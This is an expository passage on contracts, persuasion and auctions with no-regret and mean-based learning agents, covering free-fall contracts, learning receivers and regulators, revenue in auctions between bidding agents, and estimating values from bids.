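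Suppose the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The agent chooses high effort in the first half, after which both levels of effort have a total payoff of about T/12. Once the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the agent switches to moderate effort, whose total falls to zero over the remaining T/2 rounds. The agent ends up with about zero, while the principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, for a total of 5T/12 instead of T/3.

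In what Guruganesh and colleagues call a free-fall contract, the principal offers one contract for part of the horizon and then pays nothing. They prove that if the principal pays a share of the proceeds, a free-fall contract is the best strategy against any mean-based agent, and the principal can efficiently compute both the share and the time of the switch. Free-fall contracts are also optimal when the principal may only scale a given list of payments up or down. A principal who can change the payments separately can sometimes do better.

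A free-fall contract can also help the agent. Suppose doing nothing is free and succeeds with probability 0.2, moderate effort costs 0.12 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and high effort costs 0.44 and succeeds with probability 0.8. The best fixed contract pays the agent nothing, so the principal earns 0.2 per round and the agent earns zero.

If the principal instead pays a share of 0.8 for three quarters of the rounds and then nothing, the agent chooses high effort followed by moderate effort. The principal now averages 0.22 per round and the agent 0.12. A no-swap-regret agent would stop working as soon as the pay stopped, so the principal would have no reason to offer the generous share. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the gains for both sides can be arbitrarily large relative to the best fixed contract, although in many cases the agent is worse off.

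To keep its advantage, the principal has to know when the relationship will end. In the first example, the agent stops working after T rounds. If the game lasts a quarter longer than planned and the principal still pays nothing, the principal's average profit falls back to 1/3. If the horizon may be anywhere between T and γT, the advantage the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero as γ grows.

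### Receivers and regulators who learn

Bayesian persuasion normally requires the receiver to know the signalling scheme. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a sender who does not announce the scheme and a receiver who learns from experience how to respond to each signal. It shows that if the sender keeps the same scheme, a receiver with average regret δ behaves like one whose choices fall about δ per round short of optimal.

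The prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge indifferent when he recommends conviction, so a learning judge might acquit without losing anything. He can make his recommendations more reliable by some margin m, but he then loses convictions in about a share m of the rounds. Each wrong acquittal now lowers the judge's payoff by about m, so if her average regret per round is δ, she can make this mistake in at most a share δ/m of the rounds. The prosecutor's two losses, m and δ/m, are equal when m = √δ. With regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, δ is 0.001 and the prosecutor loses about 0.03 per round, ignoring constant factors. Lin and Chen prove that in some cases the sender cannot guarantee a smaller loss.

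If the receiver has low swap regret for each signal, the sender can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most order δ, even if the sender changes the scheme over time. The result also covers contracts and other problems in which the learner has no private information. Lin and Chen give an example in which a sender does much better against a mean-based receiver.

The judge is safe from this because she has only two actions. Suppose the prosecutor tells the truth in the first half of the rounds and then always recommends conviction. A mean-based judge keeps trusting him for another 0.375T rounds, until half of his recommendations to convict have been wrong. He wins convictions in 52.5% of all rounds, fewer than the 60% he would win with his best fixed scheme.

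*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops the fixed prior that Lin and Chen still assume. In its example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug, and both then learn whether it was good. If they knew what share of drugs were good, the company would face the same problem as the prosecutor. But good and bad drugs may arrive in any order. The company's benchmark is the best single trial it could have used for every drug, taking into account how the regulator would have responded to that trial.

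The company cannot succeed against every possible regulator, because one early mistake could permanently change the regulator's behaviour. Even low swap regret does not rule this out, because a regulator with private information about the drugs can easily have low swap regret while using that information only after certain trials. Camara and colleagues therefore assume that the regulator has low counterfactual internal regret, which requires it to make full use of any information that its decisions under other trials would have revealed.

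The company forecasts the quality of the next drug from the qualities of past drugs, then picks the trial that would be best if the forecast were the prior and the regulator responded only approximately optimally. It ignores the regulator's past decisions, so the regulator cannot gain by manipulating the company. If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's average regret goes to zero under some further conditions, though the forecasting errors shrink only like T^(−1/4). If the regulator may know more, some regret can remain, because the company has to prepare for the worst kind of private information.

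### When every bidder learns

If all players have low regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. If they all have low swap regret, it approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by replacing one action with another every time it plays that action. Under either condition, the players may keep changing their actions, and an auction can have several possible outcomes.

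In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two advertisers who each give a value to a bidding agent, which then bids for them in a long series of auctions. In their second-price simulation, both agents used Hedge and the values were 1 and 0.5. The average price was about 0.27, compared with the 0.5 that truthful bidding would produce.

The high-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, the other agent loses whatever it bids, so it has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that its bids stay spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5. Earlier work found that agents learn to bid truthfully if they first try all bids at random for long enough.

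An advertiser can therefore gain by misreporting its value to its own agent, even though a second-price auction gives it no reason to misreport to the auctioneer. For example, an advertiser with a true value of 0.4 always loses to a rival with a value of 0.5 if it reports honestly. If it instead tells its agent that its value is 1, it almost always wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction.

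For first-price auctions, by contrast, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents settle into a stable distribution of bids, the one with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the other's value. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction would give the same outcome, so the advertisers have no reason to misreport their values to their agents.

Other no-regret algorithms can keep first-price revenue low. Suppose both agents have value 1 and in each round they make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. The average price is about 0.46, and each agent wins half the auctions and earns 0.27 per round. No fixed bid would earn more. Both agents have high swap regret, though, because an agent that raised its bids of 0 by a cent would win all those auctions instead of half.

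Low swap regret rules out such patterns. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, consider bids in steps of 1/k. If every bidder has average swap regret of at most δ, average revenue falls below the second-highest value by at most 3/k plus a term of order δk². With the best general swap-regret algorithm, the δk² term falls to order ε after about k⁵/ε² rounds.

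This bound is much lower than earlier ones, which grew faster than any power of k. But for bids in whole cents, with k = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is still 10^14 rounds, ignoring constants, or about 3,000 years at one auction per millisecond. In Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments, revenue rose much sooner.

Advertisers again have a reason to misreport their values to their agents when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one, and the two advertisers have equal values. If both report truthfully, the auctioneer collects 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium of the reporting game, one advertiser exaggerates its value as much as possible, the other understates its value, and the auctioneer collects 11%. As with the Q-learning market makers that overcharged, nobody has to program the agents to collude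 for this to happen.

### Working out values from bids

Economists often estimate what bidders are willing to pay by assuming that their bids are in equilibrium. This assumption fits online advertising badly, because bids there often rise and fall in cycles. In 2015, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed assuming only that each bidder has low regret. Braverman and colleagues report that the three found behaviour on Microsoft's Bing largely consistent with low regret, since for most bidders there was a value per click at which their bids had no regret.

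Hartline explains how the method works. Suppose an advertiser with a fixed value v won 40% of auctions and paid 0.12 per auction on average. A constant bid of 0.5 would have won 60% and cost 0.24. If the advertiser's average regret is at most r, then

0.4v − 0.12 ≥ 0.6v − 0.24 − r,

so v is at most 0.6 + 5r. Suppose also that a constant bid of 0.2 would have won 20% and cost 0.03. The same calculation shows that v is at least 0.45 − 5r. An advertiser with no regret therefore has a value between 0.45 and 0.6, and one with an average regret of 0.01 has a value between 0.4 and 0.65.

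Every alternative bid adds another limit of this kind. If no value satisfies all the limits at r = 0, the analyst can choose the value that requires the least regret. The analyst needs records, or good estimates, of what the alternative bids would have won and cost.

Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti later added the assumption that bidders are more likely to have values that imply less regret. In laboratory experiments with human bidders, their method predicted values better than classical models did. Noti and Syrgkanis applied the approach to online advertising auctions, where it predicted how bidders would react to a change in supply better than standard econometric methods did.
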